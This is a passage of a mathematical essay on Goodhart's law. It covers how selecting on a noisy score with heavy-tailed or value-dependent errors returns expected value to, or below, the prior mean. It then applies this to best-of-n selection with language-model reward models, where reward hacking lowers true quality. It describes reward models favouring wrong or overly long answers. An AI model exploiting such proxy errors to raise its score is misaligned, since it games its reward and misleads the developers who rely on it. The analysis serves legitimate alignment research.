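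## Beyond the peak: return to the prior mean, and when value falls below it

If both components of the error are normal, expected true value eventually rises again. With a heavy-tailed contaminating component, it returns toward the prior mean, so an official who sees a score far beyond the peak expects little more from that option than from one picked at random. This holds for every ε above 0, provided the error is independent of true value. Otherwise, expected true value can fall below the prior mean, in some cases without limit.

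### Ignoring an extreme observation

Statisticians first studied this behaviour because they did not want one wild observation to ruin an estimate. De Finetti noticed in 1961 that a Bayesian, who revises a prior distribution in the light of data, can end up disregarding an observation that lies far enough from the others. Lindley later suggested using heavy-tailed error distributions to achieve this. Dawid published sufficient conditions for it in 1973, and O'Hagan published simpler ones in 1979. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) recounts this history.

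Let p be the prior density of the true value, g the density of the noise and f the density of the scores. Bayes' rule gives

p(v | u) = p(v) · g(u − v) / f(u)

The argument depends on the ratio g(u − v) / g(u), which compares how likely a score of u is when the true value is v with how likely it is when the true value is 0. For heavy-tailed noise such as the Cauchy, this ratio approaches 1 for any fixed v as the score grows. With Cauchy noise, a score of 100 is only 4 percent more likely when the true value is 2 than when it is 0. With standard normal noise, it would be about 10^86 times more likely. When the score is equally likely under every plausible true value, it contains no information about which is correct, and the official's beliefs return to the prior.

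The other conditions deal with implausible true values. The noise density must decline steadily in its tail, and the ratio's largest value over all scores, taken separately for each true value, must have a finite average over the prior. Then f(u) / g(u) also tends to 1, and p(v | u) tends to p(v). For noise whose density shrinks like x^(−ρ), Andrade and O'Hagan reduce the main requirement to a comparison of tails. The prior's tail must be lighter than any power law, or its density must shrink like v^(−c) with c greater than ρ + 1. The extra 1 keeps the average finite, because the ratio's largest value grows roughly like v^ρ.

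The distribution of true value given the score can return to the prior even when its mean does not. *Conflicting information and location parameter inference* (Desgagné and Angers, 2007) gives a separate condition for each. For sufficiently regular noise, the distribution returns to the prior if p(v) / g(v) tends to 0 for large v, and the mean also returns if v · p(v) / g(v) tends to 0. Suppose that p shrinks like v^(−3.5) and g like x^(−3). After an extreme score u, the odds that a large true value produced it are roughly u^(−1/2), so the score almost certainly came from a large error. But in the rare case that it didn't, the true value is about u, which adds about u · u^(−1/2) = u^(1/2) to the mean. Expected true value therefore grows without limit as u increases, even though the chance that the option is exceptional goes to zero.

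If the true values have the heavier tail by a wide enough margin, the official believes the score, and the expected error, instead of the expected true value, returns to its prior mean.

A normal prior is a strong assumption in this setting. Andrade and O'Hagan show that the tail exponents of independent observations add when the observations agree, so enough agreeing trials can outweigh a power-law prior at any distance from its mean. No fixed number of them can outweigh a normal prior at every distance. With τ = 1 and standard Cauchy errors, the official would need about a dozen independent trials all reporting 10 before believing them.

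### When the core's noise level is also unknown

So far the official has known how wide the core noise is. If that width is uncertain too, a huge score might mean that all the trials are noisier than expected. Andrade and O'Hagan estimate a standard deviation from the observations 1, 2, 2, 4 and a fifth that they move progressively further out. With Student's t errors, the estimate levels off at 4.76, compared with 2.69 without the fifth observation. A distant outlier therefore still raises the estimate, even though moving it further out eventually has almost no effect.

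Hamura and colleagues show that a contamination model can remove this residue. If a single Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom describes all the errors, an extreme outlier multiplies the density of beliefs about the noise level σ by σ^α, which permanently favours larger values. In their contamination model, the heavy-tailed component, which can even be a Student's t distribution, does not scale with σ. The outlier therefore contains no information about σ, and beliefs converge to what they would have been without it.

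The result also requires that, with k outliers, the prior for σ have a finite moment of order slightly above kα. If the prior's tail is clearly heavier than that, beliefs never settle, because an ever larger σ remains a better explanation than a gross error. Hamura and colleagues fitted a line to five points, giving each a 10 percent prior chance of being an outlier, and displaced the last point by 0.1 or by 100. With the larger displacement, the 95 percent interval for the line's height at one position widened from 1.24 to 1.44 under a prior that met the condition, and from 1.90 to 60.7 under one that did not. An official can therefore dismiss an extreme score only if they already know reasonably well how noisy ordinary trials are.

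### The limit for everything above a bar

The Bayesian results concern a score of exactly u. Kwa and Thomas proved a corresponding theorem for the threshold curve in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). It requires V and X to be independent, V to have a finite mean, and X to be subexponential. For two independent errors X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution as X, that means

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) → 2 as t → ∞

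The sum of two such errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, because a large sum almost always comes from one huge error rather than two moderate ones. Power laws, log-normal distributions and stretched exponentials all have this property, and heavy-tailed distributions without it are hard to construct.

The true value must also have a tail that is lighter by more than a linear factor:

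t^q · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some q > 1

Under these conditions, M(t) tends to E[V]. The linear factor matters because an option that passes the threshold because of its high true value is worth about t, so the share of such options among those that pass must fall faster than 1/t.

The proof expresses M(t) as an average of v, weighting each true value by p(v) · P(X ≥ t − v). It then splits the range of v using a distance h that grows slowly with t. For Cauchy errors and t = 10,000, h could be 100.

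| True value | What it takes to clear the bar | Contribution as t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Below −h | A bad option with an error above t + h | Vanishes, since both are rare |
| −h to h | An error close to t | Tends to the prior mean |
| h to t − h | A sizeable value and a sizeable error | Vanishes, since one huge error is far likelier |
| Above t − h | A value that nearly reaches the bar alone | Vanishes, since V has the lighter tail |

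When v is between −h and h, the chance of a large enough error hardly depends on v. In the Cauchy example, it stays within about 1 percent of its value at v = 0. Selecting options that score above the threshold therefore leaves the distribution of v in this range almost unchanged, and as h grows, the range comes to include nearly every option.

The *AISC team report* checks the related pointwise curve numerically. It computes expected true value for values and errors with various tail weights, and the cases in which expected true value does not grow without limit agree with the theorem.

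### Why the mixture weight does not affect the limit

Since ε only scales a mixture's tail, it does not affect whether the tail is subexponential or how fast it declines relative to the tail of V. With normal true values and a Cauchy component, expected true value therefore returns to the prior mean whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion.

The table shows the pointwise curve when true values and core noise are both N(0, 1) and the contaminating component is a standard Cauchy.

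| Share of gross errors (ε) | Peak score | Height of peak | Value at 10 | Value at 20 | Value at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.74 | 2.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 7.63 | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.25 | 4.51 | 2.83 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| None | No peak | No peak | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |

When gross errors are rarer, expected true value peaks higher and starts to fall at a higher score, but by a score of 20 the three contaminated curves have merged. The line for pure normal noise is far from them at that score.

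The order of the limits therefore matters. Expected true value approaches u/2 as ε shrinks to 0 at any fixed score, but it approaches 0 as the score grows with ε fixed at any value above 0. An official needs to consider how high the scores will go before treating a very small ε as zero.

The limit also depends on errors being unbounded. If the recording system cannot register an error above 1,000, the noise is light-tailed, the theorem no longer applies, and a score of 1,100 would imply a true value of at least 100. With true values drawn from N(0, 1), no agency would ever see such a score. At scores well below 1,000, the curve looks the same as it would with unbounded errors.

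### How fast value returns to the prior mean

The formulas for normal true values give the rate of decline directly. Suppose the contaminating density shrinks like x^(−(α+1)), so that the probability of an error above x shrinks like x^(−α). Far beyond the peak, the density of scores has the same shape:

log f(u) ≈ constant − (α + 1) · log u

Multiplying the slope of log f by −τ² gives the pointwise curve, and multiplying the hazard rate of the score by τ² gives the threshold curve:

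m(u) − prior mean ≈ τ²(α + 1) / u

M(t) − prior mean ≈ τ²α / t

The mixture weight drops out because it only changes the constant in log f. For a Cauchy component, α = 1, and the approximation m(u) ≈ 2/u accounts for the last two columns of the table. When the threshold and the exact score are the same large number, the threshold curve is lower than the pointwise curve, since most options that pass the threshold score well above it.

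The same approximation holds for any prior with a sufficiently light tail, not only a normal one, with the prior's variance in place of τ². This is because power-law noise is slightly more likely to produce an error of u − v than an error of u, by a factor of about 1 + (α + 1)v/u. Weighting the prior by this factor raises its mean by (α + 1)/u times its variance.

Under independence, a high score is less informative when the noise has heavier tails. With τ = 1 and a score of 100, the expected advantage over a random option is 0.02 for a Cauchy component and 0.04 for Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. For the stretched exponential that arises when the standard deviation is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the advantage shrinks more slowly, as τ²/u^(1/3), and is about 0.22.

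When the highest-scoring of n candidates is selected, its expected advantage over the prior mean eventually shrinks like n^(−1/α), because the top score grows like n^(1/α). With 1 percent Cauchy contamination (α = 1) and τ = σ = 1, the expected true value of the best-scoring of 100,000 candidates is only about 0.006 above the prior mean. Doubling the number of candidates halves that advantage. If α were 3, halving it would take eight times as many candidates.

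### Selection cannot do worse than chance if errors are independent

The threshold curve can approach the prior mean but cannot go below it, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves in a few lines. Fix the error at some value x. An option then clears the bar exactly when V ≥ t − x, and the average of V above any cut-off is at least its overall average. This is true for every x, so it remains true after averaging over the errors of the options that pass:

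E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]

The best-of-n curve has the same floor, because the winner's expected value is an average of M over the runner-up's possible scores. The same argument shows that, for any level c, V is at least as likely to exceed c among the options that pass as among all options. This kind of selection is therefore no more likely than a random draw to produce a very bad option.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a case where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the bar rises, the expected goal increases and then drops sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe further optimization as harmful to the goal, which is true compared with stopping at the peak. But the expected goal never falls below its prior mean of 0.5, because the error is independent of the goal.

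A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the title because ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may be bad. If an alignment technique, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, adds nothing to the value of the model's outputs, the model is no more aligned than it was at the start. That answer is fair, but it makes the damage depend on how good a random option is, which the theorem does not address.

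### Noise with several modes

The expected true value at an exact score can still fall below this floor. In the AI Safety Camp team's "rollercoaster" example, true values are uniform and errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1. Suppose true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and each error is exactly −1, 0 or 1. A score of 0.4 then implies a true value of 0.4. A score of 0.6 is too high for an option with no error, so it implies an error of 1 and a true value of −0.4. But the options that score at least 0.6 have an average true value of 0.05, because they include scores up to 1.5, where the true value is 0.5.

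For normal true values, m(u) equals the prior mean minus τ² times the slope of log f. Expected true value is therefore below the prior mean exactly where f increases with the score. This cannot happen at positive scores if the prior mean is 0 and the noise is symmetric around a single peak at 0, as in every contaminated normal discussed so far. It can happen when gross errors tend to be about the same size, as they might if one faulty procedure caused them all.

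Suppose that true values and core noise are N(0, 1), and that a clerical mistake adds exactly 10 to one score in a hundred. A score of 8 almost certainly includes the mistake. Without it, the option would have scored −2, so its expected true value is −1. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 0, and one that scores 12 has an expected true value of 1. Among options affected by the mistake, expected true value still rises with the score, but the official has to subtract 10 first. The average true value of all options that score at least 8 is 0.11, just above the floor of 0.

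### Errors that depend on true value

The simplest way to break the floor is a negative correlation between value and error. Let V and X be jointly normal with mean 0 and covariance c. The pointwise curve is again a straight line through the origin, with slope

(τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c)

The slope is negative when c is below −τ², which is possible only if the noise has a larger standard deviation than the true values. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and c = −1.5, the slope is −1/4, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1. Here the errors lower the scores of good options and raise the scores of bad ones so much that the ranking is reversed. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same model in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, but they assume that true values vary more than errors do, so the slope cannot be negative and the expected true value always grows with the score.

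*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes how to construct cases in which M(t) falls without limit even though the measurement is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero for every true value. In a simple example, true values follow the Laplace distribution. Options with positive values have no error, and an option with a negative value v has an error of e^(2|v|) or −e^(2|v|) with equal probability. An option scores above a million only if it is worth more than a million, which practically never happens, or if it is worth less than about −6.9 and has an upward error. Options that score above a million are therefore worth about −7.9 on average.

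These errors grow enormously as options get worse, but the problem can occur even when the variance is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, and only the thickness of its tail varies. Strong selection favours the goal values with the thickest tail. If those are the lowest values, the expected value of the goal falls to minus infinity.

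The reassuring result for light-tailed error can also fail when the error depends on the true value. The discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes a counterexample in which V is N(0, 1). The error is N(0, 4), with a standard deviation of 2, when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. For every true value, the error is unbiased and light-tailed, and its spread is never greater than that of independent N(0, 4) noise.

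| Bar | Average true value, independent errors | Average true value, no error outside −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |

With independent errors, M(t) grows without limit. In the counterexample, its limit is 1, not 0 as the comment tentatively suggests. Extreme scores there come almost entirely from options with true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, and options near 1 need the smallest errors to reach such scores. The comment's lesson still holds: removing the errors from the best options makes strong selection worse, because those options can no longer benefit from positive errors as mediocre ones do. The guarantee for light tails relies on good options being overrated as often and by as much as mediocre ones.

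Majka and El-Mhamdi's main example combines dependence with a heavy tail. True value is exponential with mean 1, so it cannot be negative. Given a true value of v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v · [(x/η)^α − 1]) for x ≥ η

where η is the smallest possible error. Averaged over all options, the error follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α. But large errors go with low values, and for high bars

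E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ (η/t)^α

Expected value falls below the prior mean of 1 toward 0, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when α is larger, which means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a bar of 100, expected value is about 0.0001 for α = 2 and 0.000001 for α = 3. If value and error kept the same distributions but were independent, the figures would be about 1.02 and 1.03.

The reversal comes from how the example ties errors to values. An error of size x is likely only for options worth no more than about (η/x)^α, and this limit shrinks faster as x grows when α is large. The example shows that a record of past errors is not enough to predict what strong selection will do, because an agency would also have to know which options the large errors came from. It does not show that lighter tails are generally more dangerous, since other forms of dependence may behave differently.

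When α is at least 1, the error in this example has a light tail at every positive true value. The tail is heavy only when options of all values are pooled, much as pooling normal errors of different widths can produce a heavy-tailed scale mixture.

### The objection to independence

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but found its independence assumption implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people, smiles and happiness would be unrelated. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like independent random noise.

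The authors had already acknowledged in the post that value and error will not be independent, and that dependence can also help, since some very good plans are easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. In replies to other commenters, they explained that earlier work had modelled how pursuing one goal can damage another. They found it more interesting that bad outcomes are possible even when error is independent of value. They also knew of no simple assumption about dependence that would produce unlimited harm. They consider extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy breaks down in unusual situations, more important overall, and they expect similar theorems to hold under considerably weaker assumptions.

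The reply supports using the theorem to show that expected value can fall even when error and value are not linked, but where the reviewer's examples apply, it does not justify using the prior mean as a forecast or the floor as a safety guarantee.

Contaminated noise allows a partial answer. Suppose that gross errors are more common among some kinds of option than others, but that the size of a gross error does not depend on the option's value. If the gross errors are heavy-tailed enough, nearly all extreme scores come from affected options, and the limit theorem applies within that group. Expected true value then tends to

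E[V | the option has a gross error]

When gross errors affect options at random, the limit is the prior mean. If the affected options have normally distributed values with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and their errors are Cauchy, an option that scores 20 has an expected value of about −0.9. In the reviewer's first example, the affected options are the worlds full of smiling dummies, and the limit is the average value of those worlds. Manipulative proposals fit this model less well, because the skill that makes a proposal persuasive may also determine how much harm it does.

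## Rise and fall in language models: what best-of-n experiments show

A developer can generate n answers and keep the one that a reward model rates highest, which means choosing by a noisy score. Researchers can measure the best-of-n curve directly by repeating this for increasing n and grading the winners. In many experiments, true value rises and then falls, as it would with contaminated noise. But errors that depend on an answer's quality would produce the same shape, and some measured curves drop below the level of a randomly picked answer, which errors independent of quality cannot cause.

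### How best-of-n fits the selection model

The answers to one prompt are independent draws from the language model, so they correspond to the agency's interventions. The reward model's rating is the score U, the answer's real quality is V, and the error X is the difference between them. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so X varies only because the answers do. Since the error is a property of the answer, assuming that it is independent of quality is less natural than it would be for a laboratory instrument.

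The scale of the scores doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only their ranking. Replace each score with its percentile x, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let r(x) be the average true value of answers at that percentile. This is the pointwise curve m with its horizontal axis relabelled. The highest of n percentiles has density n · x^(n−1), so the best-of-n curve is

B(n) = ∫₀¹ r(x) · n · x^(n−1) dx

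B(1) is the prior mean, the average quality of a single answer. As n grows, B(n) approaches r(1), the average quality of the highest-scoring answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which the quality r(x) of an answer at score percentile x is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to have a maximum of 1. Quality rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. For the best of n answers, the formula gives an expected quality of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, 0.19 again at n = 156, and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

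### A parabola up to 60,000 candidates

Human grading of so many answers would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers with a proxy and graded the selected answers with the gold model, on a scale where the average unselected answer scores 0.

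They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers is from the model's original distribution. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new scores well.

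The parabola peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Larger proxies have a smaller β, and their curves peak higher and at a larger d. A small shift in the peak's distance changes the best n by a lot. If the peak moves from d = 1.5 to d = 1.8, the best n rises from about 25 to about 68, and at d = 3 it is about 22,000.

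The size of the model that writes the answers mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The point at which selection starts to do harm therefore seems to depend mainly on the reward model.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. For a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winners of one run were far more erratic:

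| Candidates (n) | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy rated a tornado far above the right answer, a sponge. But the gold model also made a mistake, rating a pothole slightly above a sponge. "True value" in this experiment means the gold model's score, so the curves don't show the gold model's own errors about what people want.

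### More training data raises the peak slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2 percent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent.

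The data distinguish slow growth from fast growth much better than they distinguish one slow-growth formula from another. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent. The search also stopped at 8,192 candidates, so the study recorded that point as the peak of any curve that was still rising.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which the answers' true rewards are independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The gain from selection therefore cannot exceed the gain from picking the best of 2M normal draws, which is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. Real reward models also generalise to answers they have never compared. The theory represents this only crudely, by letting the same answers be relevant to several prompts.

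Contaminated noise would produce the same kind of growth. If a gross error always gets the top score when one is present, the best n satisfies n · ln n ≈ 1/ε, where ε is the share of gross errors, and the winner's expected true value at that n grows like √(ln(1/ε)). If ε falls as a power of M, this peak value rises like √(ln M). The growth of the peak is therefore consistent with contamination but is not evidence for it over other explanations.

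The theory also doesn't explain the fall. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy to show that the limit is attainable. This proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a higher score always means a higher expected reward, and the curve can level off but never decline. The curve can decline only if the reward model's scores differ from those expected values.

### Can the curve turn more than once?

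Khalaf and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when true reward falls beyond some threshold while the proxy score and the divergence keep increasing. Their definition takes the largest threshold with this property. But if true reward keeps falling after its peak, every later point also has the property, so the peak is the smallest such threshold. They clearly mean the peak, and use "hacking threshold" throughout for the number of candidates at which true reward is highest.

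They also state a theorem that, for "any bounded, non-negative true reward", B(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The full version in the appendix adds only the condition that the reward is not zero everywhere.

The theorem is false as stated. Take the reward

r(x) = x − 1.776x² + 0.924x³

which lies between 0 and 0.18 for every percentile. Integrating each term gives

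B(n) = n/(n + 1) − 1.776n/(n + 2) + 0.924n/(n + 3)

| Candidates (n) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1390 |
| 2 | 0.1483 |
| 5 | 0.1423 |
| 10 | 0.1399 |
| 100 | 0.1460 |
| 1,000 | 0.1478 |

The curve rises until about n = 2, falls until about n = 10 and then rises again. Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting the curve's shape from the slope of r at the lowest and highest percentiles. Both slopes are positive here, so the rule wrongly predicts steady improvement.

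The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The slope of B(n) is the average of r(x) · (1/n + ln x) over the winner's percentile. For any given n, this product changes sign at most once as x increases. By Karlin's theorem, if a fixed function changes sign once, its average over the winner's percentile changes sign at most once as n increases. But the product contains n, so it is a different function for each n, and the theorem does not apply.

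Integrating by parts removes the problem:

B′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(x) · ln(1/x) · xⁿ dx

The function r′(x) · ln(1/x) does not depend on n, and it changes sign exactly as often as r′(x). So B(n) has at most as many turning points as r(x), as Gui and colleagues proved. The claim of a single turning point holds if r(x) has only one.

Contaminated noise made of two normals fails this condition because its pointwise curve rises, falls and then rises again. Its best-of-n curve also has a second rise. Capping true values at some extreme level would make them bounded, as the theorem requires, without visibly changing that shape. A developer who sees a measured curve fall therefore cannot conclude that it will keep falling.

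### Curves that fall from the start

In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts, each with 12,600 answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters. The team trained them on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers, with either accurate labels or a random 25 percent of the labels reversed. They trained four proxies for each combination, 32 in total.

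Many of the curves rose and then fell, and this pattern was stronger with reversed labels. But some fell from the start, so choosing the better-scoring of two answers was worse than choosing one at random. Others fell or stayed flat over low and middle values of n and then suddenly rose, a pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

Independent errors cannot make a curve fall from the start, because the expected true value of the winner never drops below the prior mean. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so this floor applies to each prompt and to the average over all 800. It holds however a reward model scales its scores and however errors enter them, as long as the score increases with true value and the errors are independent of true value. In the runs that fell from the start, the errors must therefore have favoured worse answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation,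 since each point at small n averages over a great many possible draws.

How far this extends to better reward models is uncertain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set, errors may show up early and make true reward decline immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that more data raises the peak. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak still rose with more data. Their noise mostly reversed close comparisons, and they trained on each comparison once. Khalaf and colleagues reversed labels regardless of how clear the comparison was and trained for five passes, which may have led their small proxies to memorise wrong labels.

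### Right and wrong answers

Mathematics and programming problems allow a stricter test because a program can check whether an answer is correct, so no gold model is needed. True value is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the best-of-n curve shows the accuracy of the selected answer. Yano and colleagues analyze selection by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one.

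Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and q the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. The higher-scoring of two answers is correct with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p exactly when q is more than one half. Whether accuracy rises at first therefore depends on how often correct answers outscore incorrect ones. With many candidates, accuracy depends instead on which group has the heavier upper tail, because the top score eventually comes from that group.

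If the scores in each group are normal, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect answers, there are four phases:

| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy at first | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | Approaches 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises | Approaches 0 |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls | Approaches 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls | Approaches 0 |

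Yano and colleagues call the combination in the second row reward hacking. The highest of many normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for the two groups gives the turnover scale:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

This is where the best incorrect answer starts to score as high as the best correct one. It indicates the order of magnitude at which selection starts to fail, not the exact peak.

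Reward models that look similar can have very different turnover scales, because the ratio is squared inside an exponential. Yano and colleagues report score statistics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column below is calculated from these rounded figures using their formula, so it is only a rough guide.

| Reward model | Means, correct and incorrect | Variances, correct and incorrect | Turnover scale |
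|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.42 and −0.86 | 0.37 and 1.3 | About 20 |
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.8 and −4.0 | 0.49 and 1.4 | About 20 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 6.4 and 2.5 | 2.2 and 7.5 | About 120 |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2 and 1.1 | 1.9 and 5.3 | About 280 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 11 and 5.7 | 22 and 28 | Over a billion |

In the full experiment, six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89 percent of cases. In about 71 percent they had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for reward hacking. Yet average accuracy kept rising up to the largest n tested, at least for these four reward models:

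| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 256 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% |

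One reason for the gap is that some turnover scales are far above 8,192. Another is that the standard deviation depends on both tails of the score distribution, while best-of-n selection depends only on the upper tail. For all six reward models on GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed toward low values. Incorrect answers range from near misses to nonsense, and the low scores of the nonsense answers increase the standard deviation without making any incorrect answer more likely to be selected. Comparing standard deviations can therefore suggest reward hacking where comparing upper tails would not.

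The steep fall in the hacking cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. A sample of 8,192 from only 10,000 answers usually includes the highest-scoring one, so accuracy on a problem depends largely on whether that answer is correct. If the hacking cases are those in which measured accuracy fell, they are mostly problems whose top answer happened to be wrong, and their average accuracy would approach zero even if scoring errors were independent of correctness.

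The normal distribution describes these scores only roughly. Yano and colleagues tested whether each problem's scores could be normal, using Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems. With the RAMO reward model, the scores of correct answers passed in 47 percent of cases and those of incorrect answers in about 5 percent. When the test used a skewed version of Student's t distribution instead, the figure for correct answers rose to 81 percent. Passing such a test gives little information about scores more extreme than those in the sample.

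In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the selection rule based on the tail of the reward distribution. As Yano and colleagues summarise it, picking the highest score works when the tail is light, but a heavy tail calls for a more cautious rule. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy tail does no harm if it comes from the correct answers. Roger found the same in simulations, where a heavy tail did no harm if it came from the true values rather than the noise.

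### Independent errors or errors tied to quality

If errors were independent of correctness, correct and incorrect answers would have the same spread of scores, and correct ones would score higher on average. With heavy-tailed errors, accuracy would rise and eventually fall back to the prior mean p, the share of answers that are correct. Yano and colleagues' theorem includes this outcome as a "critical" phase. They expect it to be very rare because, with normal scores, it requires correct and incorrect answers to have identical score distributions. With power-law errors, it requires only that the two upper tails match, so correct answers can still score higher on average.

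Their score statistics are evidence against full independence. Among the cases where correct answers had the higher mean, incorrect answers had the wider spread about 80 percent of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. But incorrect answers range from near misses to nonsense, which could explain some of this difference even if the reward model's errors were independent of a finer measure of quality. The 11 percent of cases where incorrect answers had the higher mean are harder to explain that way, although some may be problems with too few correct answers to give a reliable average.

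The next table compares how fast two curves decline: Gao and colleagues' parabola, with its peak placed at n = 38, and the curve from the earlier example, in which 1 percent of errors are gross and upward ones always win. It shows each curve's height above the average answer as a percentage of its peak height.

| Candidates (n) | Independent gross errors | Gao and colleagues' parabola |
|---|---|---|
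| 10 | 82% | 92% |
| 38 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 57% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | −42% |

The parabola falls much more slowly, but it continues below zero. The slow decline alone does not rule out independent gross errors, because narrower gross errors produce a gentler fall and because the measured curves average over many prompts. If gross errors are common on some prompts and rare on others, the individual curves peak at very different values of n, and their average declines gradually.

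Independent errors cannot produce the negative values on the fitted parabola, but those values lie mostly outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. The parabola crosses zero at twice the distance of its peak, so only a curve that peaks below about 32 candidates would cross zero by n = 60,000. The claim that true value eventually falls without limit is therefore largely an extrapolation from the fitted formula.

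Gao and colleagues give a plausible mechanism for such a fall. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Strong selection then favours answers so long that their length makes them worse. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. On this account, excess length would raise the score and lower the quality, so the score's error and the answer's quality would be linked. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues accepted that only the kind of noise covered by their proof separates cleanly from other causes, and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

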